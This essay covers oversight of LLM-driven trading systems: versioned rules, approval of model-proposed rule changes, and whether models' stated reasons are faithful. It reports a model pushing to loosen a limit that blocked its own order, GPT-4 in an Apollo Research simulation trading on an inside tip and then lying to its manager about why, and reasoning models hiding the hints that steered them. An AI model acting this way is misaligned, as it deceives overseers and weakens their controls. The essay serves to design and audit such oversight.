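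According to *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), Wu changed the parameters after the firm had approved and released the models, and received about $23 million in inflated pay as a result. When the firm discovered the scheme, he allegedly changed the parameters again to hide what he had done.

These are allegations, and Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them. Mint reports that in a 2023 court filing he blamed any losses on the firm's weak controls and reckless investment decisions, and claimed that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. A complete record of parameter changes could test that claim by showing how often his colleagues had done so.

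The fund could have this problem on a small scale. Suppose the cap is in a table that the risk analyst can edit. The analyst changes the cap from 0.10 to 0.12 at 14:02, the order passes at 14:03, and the analyst changes the cap back at 14:04. An auditor who looks at the table the next day will find the correct cap and unchanged code.

If the cap is part of the version, the edit changes the hash, and the server can refuse to run the unapproved version. If that version runs anyway, the rule trace for the 14:03 order will contain a hash that matches no approved version. It also helps to remove the analyst's access to the live parameters, so that only the deployment program can write them, and to have that program accept only approved versions.

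### Checks at deployment

Before version 7 takes effect, the fund can run its past orders through both versions and list every order whose result differs. For this change, the list should contain exactly the orders that would have brought a holding to more than 10% but no more than 12% of equity. If it includes an order that would have led to an 8% holding, or omits one that would have led to 11%, there is a mistake somewhere.

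Past orders won't cover every situation, so the fund should add invented cases, such as a holding of exactly 10%, a missing count of held shares, a price that is six seconds old, and the same order sent twice. It should also delete any old function still on the servers, or at least test it. The SEC noted that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed that it had lost its counter.

The European Commission requires firms to test for unintended behaviour in an environment separate from the live one. It also requires a yearly stress test with twice the highest number of messages in the previous six months. This test is useful for rules like the fund's because heavy load may delay prices, and the five-second limit could then defer most orders.

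On the day of the change, the fund can load version 7 onto every server and set it to take effect at 14:00. Each server then reports its hash, and the system sends no orders to a server that reports the wrong one or doesn't respond. The hash has to come from the running program, because a server can have the new file on its disk while still running the old version.

The fund can also test every server by sending it a dummy order for 1,000 shares of X, marked so that it can't reach the market. Any server that returns ALLOW is still applying the 12% cap.

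Installing new code in stages, as Knight did, often makes sense because it reduces how many orders a faulty version can affect. But two versions then run at the same time, so the release record has to list which version each server runs. A staged release makes less sense for a new limit, since whether an order passed would depend on which server received it.

The fund also needs a way to return to version 6 if version 7 turns out to be faulty. Knight's attempt to roll back failed because incoming orders still had the flag that activated Power Peg. A safe rollback restores a complete version, including the meaning of its inputs, and the fund should test it in advance. The log should record the rollback as a new event, such as "version 6 in force again from 14:20", or an auditor will judge later orders by the wrong cap.

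Going back to version 6 would also raise the cap to 12%, which the fund may particularly want to avoid in an emergency. It could instead stop all purchases and cancel its unfilled orders. The European Commission requires firms to be able to cancel such orders immediately. Staff also have to know when to intervene. According to the SEC, Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system and tried to repair SMARS while it was still sending orders. With a written condition, such as "disconnect any server that reports the wrong hash", staff don't have to decide under pressure.

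These checks take time, and a fund sometimes has to change a limit quickly. The European Commission requires a review before any material change, but the depth of the review can vary with the size of the change. The fund could also prepare stricter versions, perhaps with caps of 5% and 0%, and have the head of risk approve them in advance, so that in an emergency someone only has to activate one. Looser versions should not be approved in advance this way, whether a person or a model proposes them.

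## Letting the model change its own rules

Suppose that on the evening after the 10% cap blocked its order for X, the fund's model reviews the day, concludes that the fund missed a good purchase, and proposes raising the cap to 12%. If the fund adopts this as version 8 and the model repeats the order the next morning at the same prices, the order passes. An auditor who checks each order against the version in force will find nothing wrong on either day. But the cap no longer restrains the model, because the model had the cap raised after it blocked the order.

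When a system revises its own rules, an auditor has to check both whether each order complied with the rules and whether anyone other than the model approved them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) similarly argues that when a system changes how it is evaluated, approval has to stay with an authority that the proposed change can't modify or replace.

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) recommends that each record point to the version of the rules that governed the decision. This lets an auditor tell which rule applied, but not whether the rule should have changed.

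### What AllPath lets its model change

*AllPath* describes a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which trades at live market prices with simulated money. Each of its strategies is a readable file with four parts:

- the thesis, which explains why the account holds the position
- the rules, which set conditions for buying and selling
- the authorization, which determines whether a triggered rule notifies the operator, queues an order for approval or executes it
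- the status, which determines whether the system monitors the strategy at all

In an example file for the chip maker Nvidia, the thesis is that the company leads in AI chips and data centre hardware, with an investment horizon of 18 to 24 months. The thesis lists what would prove it wrong, such as data centre revenue growing by less than 15% for two consecutive quarters. One rule buys $8,000 of shares if the account holds none and the price is below $205, and another sells all the shares if the price falls below $170.

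A program called the sentinel checks the rules of every active strategy against current prices every 15 to 60 minutes while the market is open. It doesn't use a model. Each rule can trigger only once before the operator has to re-arm it by hand. Every order must also stay within limits on its value and on the number of trades per day, and the model can't change these limits.

The LLM's turn comes after the market closes. It receives a summary of the day that code has generated, looks up more information in a limited number of steps, writes a report, and can propose revisions to the strategy files. It can't place orders or approve its own proposals. The code applies a revision only if it passes three checks:

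1. The current file is identical, byte for byte, to the one the model started from.
2. The new version number is higher than the old one.
3. The authorization and status are unchanged.

The first check prevents an old draft from undoing a newer change. A review before release found this fault. If two proposals were waiting for the same strategy and the operator approved one that tightened a stop-loss (a rule that sells when the price falls too far), then approving the other would have silently restored the old stop. The second check keeps the file's history in order. The third prevents the model from giving itself permission to trade without approval or from switching off monitoring. Passing all three checks does not mean that a revision is a good idea.

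### Revisions with and without approval

From 11 to 27 August, every revision from the nightly review waited for the operator's decision. The operator approved four of the six revisions and vetoed two. The median wait was 8.8 hours, and the longest, over a weekend, was 80.7 hours.

The first of the six corrected a serious error. The Nvidia strategy had a target weight of 0.2, meaning 20% of the account, but its rules for buying more required a weight below 12, intended as 12%. A position that filled the entire account would have a weight of 1, so the cap had no effect. The model identified the error and proposed caps of 0.16 and 0.2. A range check like the one on the fund's cap would have caught it when someone first loaded the file.

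The same revision deleted a rule that bought more shares when the price rose, because a purchase that day had raised the average cost by 2.4%. The operator approved both changes together. Anyone can check the first change with arithmetic, but the second is a trading opinion based on one day. A single approval doesn't show how closely the operator considered each.

Both vetoes came after chip stocks had risen above the prices at which the strategies planned to buy. The model proposed buying near the current price instead, and in one case also raising the position caps. The operator thought the industry was cyclical and that it was better to wait for prices to fall. This objection could not have come from a check on the revision's format. However, these reasons come from a recollection written down on 12 September, about two weeks after the later veto. The approval screen did not require a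 reason, so an auditor has a reliable record of the vetoes but only a later account of the reasons for them.

From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, the system automatically applied 56 nightly revisions, each within about two minutes, and the checks rejected none. Twenty-four were on a "shadow" account that mirrors the operator's real holdings and never sends orders, so only 32 could lead directly to an automatic trade.

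All 56 revisions rewrote the thesis, which a reader would use to judge whether a position still made sense. In the Nvidia example, a model could respond to two bad quarters by lowering the growth condition from 15% to 10%, and the position would fit its thesis again. An auditor would have to compare the versions to see that the position had failed its original test.

Most of the revisions also edited existing rules, and 16 revisions added a total of 19 new rules. The edits had no consistent direction, since four moved a stop-loss closer to the market price and five moved one further away. Twelve edits changed a rule's state, the field that records whether the rule is armed. The freeze covers the status of a strategy but apparently not the state of each rule, so a revision might be able to disarm a strategy's stop-loss while leaving the strategy active. Freezing both would be safer.

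The operator could still change strategies through a chat with the agent, where every revision needed approval. The operator later used this chat to remove 11 of the 19 rules the model had added, a median of eight days after they were added. Four of the 11 were the same exit rule, which the model added to four strategies on 31 August and the operator removed from all four on 8 September. If that counts as one decision, the operator removed 8 of 16. Removal doesn't prove a rule was bad, since the operator may have been reorganising a strategy. Rules added in late September also had little time to be removed.

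The operator never changed an edited condition back to its earlier value. The edits may have been better than the additions, but the operator may also have missed some of them, since a changed number is harder to notice than a new rule.

### Failures that passed every check

The system's most serious problems were unrelated to the format of revisions. At one point all four live strategies had the status "draft", which the sentinel doesn't monitor, so their stop-losses were inactive for days while every page displayed the strategies as normal. The freeze on status couldn't help, because it only stops the model from changing the status and doesn't check whether the status is correct. A nightly revision that tightened one of these stops could have passed every check while the stop remained inactive.

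In another incident, the system showed an order as filled at 16:27 on Monday, when it had only been submitted. The order filled at 09:34 on Tuesday, and the operator misunderstood the position for 17 hours.

During the automatic period, the broker's system returned a success code but no order number for some order requests. The trading system recorded the orders as submitted although none existed. This used up five rules, since each could trigger only once. The operator found the problem by reading the journal.

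Errors like these can also corrupt later revisions, because the nightly review starts from the system's own records of fills and triggered rules. If those records contain orders that never existed, the model may revise a strategy in response to them. The fixes were a permanent "not monitored" label, separate columns for submission and fill times, and an error whenever a broker's reply has no order number.

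### What the checks contributed

The three checks kept the files consistent and the model's permissions fixed, but they didn't filter out bad proposals. It is unsurprising that they rejected nothing, because the code had already tested the version number and frozen fields when the model submitted a proposal, and a file had little time to change in the two minutes before the revision took effect. A related mechanism did cancel three outdated drafts from the chat on 8 September, because newer ones had arrived.

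The comparison between the two periods is weak evidence about whether human approval made the system safer. The only operator was also *AllPath*'s first author, and probably watched the system more closely than an ordinary customer would. No money was at risk. The periods were consecutive and the market changed between them, so the model may have faced different decisions. A safeguard would have restored human approval if the account lost more than a set fraction of its value, but it never tripped, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. *AllPath* claims only that the vetoes and incidents happened, not that either arrangement was safer.

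A stronger check would test what a revision does. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, with agents that performed office, command-line and customer service tasks. When an agent failed, it wrote a new rule for itself. Where possible, the system then tested the rule by rerunning up to three recorded failures and up to two tasks that had previously gone well. It kept the rule only if at least one failure improved and nothing else got noticeably worse.

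The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the system rejected 1,062. It based 383 of the rejections on reruns, and in 211 of those the rule had fixed the original problem but damaged something that used to work. A person who looked only at the original failure might well have approved all 211. On one benchmark where reruns were impractical, the system only checked whether the failure recurred in the next three sessions, and it rejected nothing.

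Testing rules one at a time wasn't enough either. In one series of tasks, an agent started slightly ahead of an unmodified copy but ended slightly behind it, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have conflicted or that the amount of text may have distracted the model.

These results probably apply only partly to trading. An office task usually has a correct result, but a trading rule that would have avoided last week's loss may just fit last week's prices. Testing a new exit rule on old data can show that it would also have sold three other positions, but not that it will make money.

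### Approval before or review afterwards

Approving revisions beforehand takes time, but the delay can matter little for nightly revisions. The US stock market is closed for 17.5 hours between one regular session and the next, so a proposal that arrives soon after the close and waits 8.8 hours loses no trading time. Delays can matter more for orders. According to AllPath's model, approval delays of 20 to 120 minutes had caused trades on the wrong side of their trigger prices, including a sale meant for above $1,050 that filled at $1,038.

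A more serious concern is that people stop reading what they approve. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a reviewer with a lot to read and little time may approve it without properly checking it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of the same agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users grant it more autonomy.

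AllPath's operator approved 53 of the 54 chat revisions that reached a decision during the automatic period. Many of these revisions may have come out of a conversation about what to change, so the high approval rate isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. The operator also vetoed two of the six nightly proposals. But nightly revisions on the paper account rose from six in two and a half weeks to 32 in the next five weeks. If they all need approval, the approver may start to skim them.

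Reviewing a rule after it takes effect avoids the queue but leaves the rule active until it is reviewed. The sentinel runs every 15 minutes, so it can compare a rule with the market more than a hundred times in eight days. *AllPath* doesn't report whether any of the 11 removed rules triggered a trade before removal, so the effect of the delay is unknown.

Removing a rule may also leave some of its effects behind. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's written description of itself from cautious to decisive, let it accumulate memories, and then restored the original description. A second model scored how decisive the agent's answers were. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 and fell only to 5.4 after the description was restored, so about two-thirds of the change remained. The test was small, with five tasks and an older model, but it suggests that restoring one file may not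 be enough if the agent keeps notes elsewhere.

In AllPath's paper account, the model had written 141 "lessons" for itself, which don't go through the three checks on revisions. One lesson, written after the late fills, was to treat each trigger price as a zone extending about 1% on either side, and not to count a fill inside that zone as a flaw in the rule. This may be sensible, but it changes the standard by which the model judges its rules without changing any rule.

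Some systems require approval before a change that loosens the rules, but allow a change that tightens them to be reviewed afterwards. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires two people to sign any change that gives agents more freedom, but lets an authorised person apply a restriction immediately and notify others later. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, lets a system tighten its own policy even without human involvement, provided the change passes a fixed set of tests. Code, rather than the model, determines whether the change is stricter. Soni's results come from his own tests of his own software, so they show that the design can run but are not independent evidence that it is safe.

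This distinction works for a cap on purchases. If the fund lowers its cap from 10% to 8%, every purchase allowed under the new cap was also allowed under the old one. It doesn't work for most trading rules. Moving a stop-loss on X from $45 to $48 limits the loss on a lasting fall but makes the fund more likely to sell in a brief dip, so the change is neither stricter nor looser. Restrictions on sales can also increase risk by keeping the fund in a position it would otherwise exit. The fund should therefore automatically approve only stricter limits on purchases.

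### A procedure for approving revisions

The fund could handle its model's proposals like this:

1. Exclude some fields from proposals altogether: authorization, the status of strategies and of individual rules, the test cases, and the approval procedure itself.
2. Require each proposal to contain one change, the hash of the version it started from, the evidence for it, and a prediction of which past orders it would have affected.
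3. Have code check the starting version, the version number, the excluded fields, and the units and ranges of every number. The code then runs past orders and the invented test cases through both versions. If the result differs from the prediction, it closes the proposal, as Soni's system does, because the model has misunderstood its own change.
4. Apply stricter limits on purchases immediately and notify the head of risk. Everything else waits for a person, and lapses after two trading days so that nobody approves it on old evidence.
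5. Show the approver how the proposal differs from the current version and from the last version that a person reviewed in full. The approver has to write down a reason when deciding. A second LLM can comment, but its opinion shouldn't authorise anything. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a system for developing trading strategies that separates the two in this way.
6. Give each new trading rule a review date, perhaps five trading days later. If nobody renews the rule, the system restores whatever was there before, so that an expired stop-loss doesn't leave a position unprotected.
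7. Test all the active rules together every month, and read the notes that the model has written for itself.
8. To undo a revision, publish the old contents under a new version number, then look for orders and notes that the revision produced while it was in force.

The head of risk would receive the model's proposal to raise the cap to 12% that same evening, with a list of the orders it would have allowed, including the blocked order for X. The comparison would show that the proposal returns the cap to its level before the head of risk lowered it at 14:00 that day. Missing one purchase is a poor reason to reverse that decision, because the lower cap was meant to block purchases of this size.

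## Producing explanations that can be checked

The head of risk who considers raising the cap will also read the model's reasons for wanting more of X, and an auditor may read them later. How far either can rely on those reasons depends on how the system produced them. There are four kinds of explanation:

| Kind | Example for the 14:03 order | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | position_limit: $120,000 against a cap of $100,000, BLOCK | Code, as the checks run |
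| Reasoning before the decision | Text in which the model weighs the news about X against the fund's holdings | LLM, before it outputs the order |
| Narrative after the decision | A note to investors about why the fund didn't buy | LLM, once the result is known |
| Feature attribution | "News added 3 points to the buy score" | A separate calculation on a numerical model |

An LLM generates text in sequence, so each word can depend on earlier words but not on later ones. A reason written after an order therefore can't have influenced it. One written before the order may have, but this isn't guaranteed. The fund's line about 5% could be either, depending on whether the output format puts the reason before or after the order.

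Asking for reasons can also change the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared LLMs' choices between risky options with and without a request for an explanation. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to textbook economic rationality, and asking for a full mathematical explanation often moved them back. A fund that tests its model without explanations and then deploys it with them has tested a different system from the one it runs. The request belongs in the recorded configuration with the rest of the model's instructions.

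### Attribution for numerical models

Many trading systems also contain numerical models, which turn figures such as recent price changes into a score and write no reasons. A common attribution method for such models uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the model's inputs, or features. For feature i, the value is:

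```
φ(i) = the sum, over every set S of features that excludes i, of

       |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)!
       ---------------------  ×  [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]
                n!
```

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in the set S, and v(S) is the model's output given only the features in S. The term in brackets is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The fraction weights that change so that φ(i) is its average over every order in which the features could be added.

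Suppose a model scores X from 0 to 10 using momentum (the recent price trend) and news. It gives 2 with neither feature, 4 with momentum alone, 3 with news alone and 9 with both. With two features, each weight is ½:

- Momentum: ½ × (4 − 2) + ½ × (9 − 3) = 4
- News: ½ × (3 − 2) + ½ × (9 − 4) = 3

The two values add up to 7, the difference between the full score of 9 and the starting score of 2. Calculating the values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of features, or 262,144 combinations for 18 features, so software such as SHAP usually estimates them. Someone also has to decide what "without news" means. Replacing the news score with zero can give a different attribution from replacing it with last year's average, so an auditor needs a record of that choice.

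Attribution methods can disagree even about a very simple model. Suppose a model outputs 1, meaning "buy", if momentum or news is positive, and 0 otherwise. When both are positive, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so a method that measures the effect of removing each feature gives both a score of 0. A method that measures the output with only one feature present gives both a score of 1, since either is enough to trigger a buy. The Shapley value gives each ½. All three results are correct, because the methods measure different things.

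Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measured how far two such methods diverge on LLM decisions. A factor is necessary to the extent that changing it changes the output, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it while removing the others preserves the output. They ranked the same factors by each measure and compared the rankings, where a correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical. The correlation was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, when LLMs matched clients with financial advisors, and 0.38 to 0.87 when LLMs scored prompts for risk.

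*Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading* (Portelli, 2026) applied SHAP and three other explanation methods to models that traded the shares in the Dow Jones index, and found that the methods mostly converged on the same features. An LLM then turned the attributions into narratives. The 12 participants in a study found the narratives and charts clear and moderately trustworthy, but their trust is not evidence that the attributions were correct.

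Some systems apply Shapley values to whole agents instead of features. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) divides credit for a portfolio among several LLM agents, and claims that this links each agent's reasoning causally to the final weights. That claim seems too strong. The calculation can measure how much an agent's recommendation moved the portfolio, but the agent may have reached its recommendation for reasons it didn't write down.

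### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Researchers often test an LLM's stated reasons by asking it a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one answer. They keep the cases in which the hint changes the answer, because a faithful explanation of those answers would mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer attributed to an expert. These features systematically influenced the LLMs, but the models' step-by-step reasoning didn't mention them. For an auditor, the absence of a factor from a model's explanation is therefore only weak evidence that the factor had no influence. If the fund's model read an analyst's opinion of X and never mentioned it, the opinion may still have driven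 the proposal.

In 2023, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, ran a simulation in which GPT-4 managed a stock portfolio under pressure to improve its results. A colleague gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. In some runs, GPT-4 traded on the tip, then told its manager that the trade was based on market trends. In its private reasoning, which the manager couldn't see, GPT-4 had acknowledged that the tip was inside information. The reasoning before the trade was better evidence than the report after it. A log of the model's inputs would have been better still, because it would have included the tip regardless of what GPT-4 wrote.

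In 2025 Anthropic tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write long reasoning before they answer. By Young's account, the study used six types of hint, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so auditors can't assume that a long, careful explanation is more honest. Anthropic also found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The experiment didn't involve trading, but something similar could happen with a trading model trained only for profit.

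Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did, so an auditor can't assume that one model's result holds for another.

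A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of their final answers. A fund that saves only the final answer may therefore discard the most useful part of the explanation. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A hint's content can also affect whether a model acknowledges it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, when solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An accurate inside tip would help a trading model, so auditors should not assume that its reasoning would mention one.

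A model may also write nearly the same reasoning for opposite answers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of runs in which models answered the same question. The reasoning in pairs with opposite answers was 96% as similar as in pairs with the same answer, and only the final attribution changed. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed by a statistically significant amount. If the fund's model wrote almost identical paragraphs before buying X on Monday and declining to buy it on Tuesday, those paragraphs would explain little of the difference.

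### Evidence from a bank

The hint tests mostly use exam questions. Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, used a financial task and newer models. They created 100 synthetic clients, each with 18 features such as age, goals and assets. Eight models and settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families matched each client with one of 13 advisors and named the three features that most influenced the choice. The researchers then changed one feature at a time to the valid value most different from the original and asked again three times.

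The named factors did contain useful information. For two Claude models, changing the factor named first altered the recommendation in about 62% of trials, compared with about 32% for the factor named third. But across all eight models, at least one unnamed factor had a stronger effect than the weakest named one in 57.6% of recommendations. The figure was 58.1% when sufficiency was measured instead.

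On the second task, scoring prompts for risk, the two rates were lower, at 25.8% and 8.9%. The design probably explains part of the difference. Each client had 15 unnamed features that could have more effect than the weakest named one, while each prompt had only three or four risky parts, so usually at most one was left unnamed. The models named "jailbreak attempt" most often, although two other categories affected their scores more, so they may have been naming the factor that sounded most serious. A trading model could likewise name "concentration risk" because it sounds serious, even if other factors affected its decision more.

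GPT-5.4 left out a factor with higher sufficiency less often when it reasoned more, but it still did so in 40% of advisor recommendations at high reasoning effort. The rate was 76% with reasoning switched off, 60% at low effort and 48% at medium effort. An auditor therefore needs to know the reasoning setting as well as the name of the model.

Asking for better explanations may help even less. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports an experiment in which DeepSeek-V3.2 was told to explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary. The model wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but the measured necessity of those steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. Auditors therefore cannot rely on an instruction such as "give your true reasons" as a control.

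The fund could test its own model as Pawar and colleagues did, by rerunning the 14:03 proposal ten times with the news about X and ten times without it. If the model proposed the purchase nine times with the news and twice without it, the news strongly influenced the proposal, even though the model's explanation was only about percentages.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests like these don't suit explanations that LLMs write about themselves. Models can respond to changes in a prompt that seem unrelated to the decision, and a single run is not definitive evidence because outputs vary. In the fund's case, removing the news also shortens the prompt, which could itself affect the output. The fund could partly control for this by substituting an unrelated news story of similar length.

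Another approach is to change the reasoning instead of the input. *RFEval* (2026) inserts altered reasoning and checks whether the model's later reasoning or answer changes. It counts reasoning as faithful only if the insertion causes such a change and the reasoning, explanation and answer are consistent with one another. By this standard, coherent reasoning that has no effect on the trade order isn't faithful.

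### Why reasoning text is still worth keeping

An explanation can leave out some influences and still help an auditor predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this by having a predictor guess a model's answers to related questions, with and without the model's explanation of an earlier answer. Across 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the explanations often improved the guesses. They also helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about the model that an outsider couldn't infer from the answer alone.

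Young also cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a model's reasoning can be useful for monitoring as long as it correlates with the behaviour the monitor is looking for, even if it doesn't perfectly match the model's internal computation.

An auditor can use a model's written reasoning as evidence if they treat admissions and omissions differently. If a fund's model wrote that it was buying a stock because of an inside tip, that would justify an investigation. If its reasoning never mentioned a tip, the auditor would still have to search the inputs for one. The reasoning can suggest what to test, but it shouldn't be the only evidence that a trade was proper.

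### The decision packet

When coded rules make a decision, the system can take the reasons from the code and use the LLM only to word them. *Designing Trust-Aware Hybrid AI Systems with Deterministic Reasoning and LLM Explanations*, an unsigned engineering account, describes a team that rebuilt its system this way after a failed test. The system wasn't for trading, and the account gives no error rates, so it is better evidence of how the design works than of how well it performs.

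The team had replayed identical inputs and found that the decisions stayed the same but the explanations varied slightly. One explanation cited context that wasn't in the inputs. Tightening the prompt and lowering the temperature reduced the variation but didn't remove it. The team then moved all the decisions into code, which produces a "decision packet" containing the decision, the rules that fired, any uncertainty tags and the permitted reasons. The LLM puts the packet into words.

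For the fund's order, the packet could look like this. To show how a tag works, it assumes that a second price feed showed $50.01 at the time:

```
{
  "decision": "BLOCK",
  "fired_rules": ["position_limit"],
  "inputs": {
    "equity_age_seconds": 12,
    "equity_usd": "1000000.00",
    "held_shares": 1400,
    "open_shares": 0,
    "order_shares": 1000,
    "price_age_seconds": 1,
    "price_usd": "50.00",
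    "second_price_usd": "50.01"
  },
  "permitted_reasons": [
    "The purchase would bring X to $120,000, or 12% of equity.",
    "The limit is 10% of equity, or $100,000.",
    "Two price feeds conflict, but the order exceeds the limit at either price."
  ],
  "rule_set_version": 7,
  "uncertainty_tags": ["CONFLICT"]
}
```

The tag keeps doubt visible even when the system makes a firm decision. The extra cent makes no difference here, but under version 6 it would have reversed the result, and a reader would need to know that the feeds disagreed. The engineering account also lists tags for unknown data, stale data and weak evidence.

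To compare packets by hash, the system has to serialize them, or turn them into text, the same way each time. Otherwise, two packets with the same contents would have different hashes if the contents were in a different order, or if one gave the price as "50" and the other as "50.00". The team therefore sorted the field names, put lists into a standard order, and left out timestamps and anything else generated during the run. The fund's rule depends on the age of its data, so its packet records the ages as inputs. A replay that recalculated them from the current time would find the old price stale and return DEFER.

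### Checking the text

Even with the packet in front of it, the LLM may add something. In Guntupalli's tests on contracts, an LLM working alone produced an average of 0.43 findings per document that the document didn't support, or about 13 across 30 contracts. The engineering team therefore checked each explanation against its packet before accepting it:

1. The explanation gives the same decision as the packet.
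2. It mentions every uncertainty tag.
3. It introduces no name, threshold or justification that is absent from the permitted reasons and the inputs.

This explanation of the fund's decision can be checked: "The system blocked an order to buy 1,000 shares of X because the purchase would have raised the holding to 12% of equity, above the 10% limit. Two price feeds conflicted, but the holding would have exceeded the limit at either price."

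An explanation would fail if it said, "The system blocked the order because X would have reached 12% of equity, above the 10% limit, at a time when bad news had made the shares volatile." The decision and both percentages are correct, but the explanation omits the conflict between the price feeds and adds the news and the volatility, which may be true but didn't cause the block.

The first two checks are fairly easy to code if the explanation has a separate field for the decision and uses fixed words for each tag. The third is harder. Code can extract every number and company name and look for them in the packet, but a vague justification may contain neither. The engineering team's checks rejected one explanation that said the system had approved something "due to sufficient historical behavior trends". The account doesn't explain how code recognises a new justification in ordinary language.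 A second LLM could look for one, but its results could vary between runs.

An explanation can also be wrong even if it uses only permitted numbers. For example, "The holding would be 10% and the limit is 12%" is wrong if the holding would be 12% and the limit is 10%. One solution is to keep the LLM from writing numbers. Microsoft (2026) describes a system in which code builds a record from a log, an LLM answers only specific questions about each entry, and a final step without an LLM merges the answers into the record. The fund could similarly have the LLM write a sentence with labelled gaps, such as "holding after purchase" and "limit", and have code fill them. If an explanation failed the checks twice, the system would show the permitted reasons without rewording them.

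Given that fallback, the fund may not need an LLM here. A fixed template is cheaper and safer for explaining one rule to one reader. An LLM helps more when several rules fire together or when readers ask their own questions. Vasileiou and Yeoh's TRACE-CS, for example, answers questions about why a schedule has one arrangement instead of another. An LLM translates the question into logic, a solver works out the explanation, and the LLM puts it into ordinary sentences. The LLM could still misunderstand the question, so the log should also keep the translated question.

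### What the replay test caught

The packets also helped the engineering team find a fault in its rules. A rule for high-risk cases ran before a rule that was supposed to deny certain cases outright, and for some combinations of inputs the first rule bypassed the second. Each rule was correct in isolation and passed its own test, but the replay tests exposed the fault.

The fund could have this problem if it banned purchases of X, but another rule cut large orders to 500 shares and stopped the evaluation before the system checked the ban. The system would then buy 500 shares of X. Evaluating every rule and applying the strictest result avoids this.

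The simplified replay test in the engineering account runs the same input twice and compares the hashes of the two packets. That test alone would miss a fault that occurs every time, because both packets would be wrong in the same way. To catch such a fault, the fund has to compare the new packet with one that someone has already reviewed. It can keep a reviewed packet for each test case it runs before a new rule set version takes effect, and add cases in which several rules apply at once.

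### Where grounding stops short of faithfulness

The three checks show that an explanation is grounded in the packet. They also show that it is faithful, but only when the rules alone made the decision, as with an ordinary log. Even then, the packet's permitted reasons must describe what the code did. If a programmer changed a rule and forgot to update its reason, the explanations would pass every check and still be wrong, so the reasons should be versioned with the rules.

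In the fund's design, the rules determine only whether an order may go ahead. Suppose the model responds to the block by proposing to buy 500 shares of X, which the position limit would allow. The packet would explain why the rules permitted the purchase, but not why the model proposed it. A note to investors should distinguish the two. The fund has checked that "the purchase was within the 10% limit", but "the model proposed it because of strong demand for X's products" is only an explanation that the model generated.

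## Finding and resolving disagreements between explanation, rule and trade

The fund's model generated the explanation "the order is 5% of equity, within the 10% limit" for its 14:03 order. Both numbers are correct, but the limit applies to the holding after the purchase, which would be 12% of equity. Version 7 of the rules therefore blocks the order.

With 1,400 shares already held, the largest purchase that version 7 allows is 600 shares:

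```
Cap in dollars      0.10 × $1,000,000  =  $100,000
Cap in shares       $100,000 ÷ $50     =  2,000
Room to buy         2,000 − 1,400      =  600 shares
```

Buying 600 shares would bring the holding exactly to the 10% limit. If the price rose by one cent before the check ran, version 7 would block that order too. If it rose to $51 after the purchase, the holding would be worth $102,000, or about 10.2% of equity, and the fund would be over its limit without sending another order. Buying 500 shares would bring the holding to 9.5%.

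An auditor who only looked up each number in the explanation would find both 5% and 10% in the records and miss the error. To catch it, the auditor has to compare the claim "within the limit" with the result in the rule trace, which is BLOCK.

### Kinds of disagreement

Disagreements differ in which records conflict, and some are visible in only one place. These examples all use the fund, and the last one assumes the share split and the 1,500-share order limit described earlier:

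| Disagreement | Explanation | Rule trace | Broker's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted trade, ungrounded reason | "Buy 500 shares because X raised its profit forecast" (no such news in the inputs) | ALLOW, 9.5% against 10% | 500 bought |
| Claim of compliance, but a breach | "The order is 5% of equity, within the 10% limit" | BLOCK, 12% against 10% | No order |
| Report differs from the fill | "Bought 500 shares" | ALLOW, 9.5% against 10% | 300 bought |
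| Reason cites a superseded rule | "X would be 9.5% of equity, under the 12% limit" | ALLOW, 9.5% against 10%, version 7 | 500 bought |
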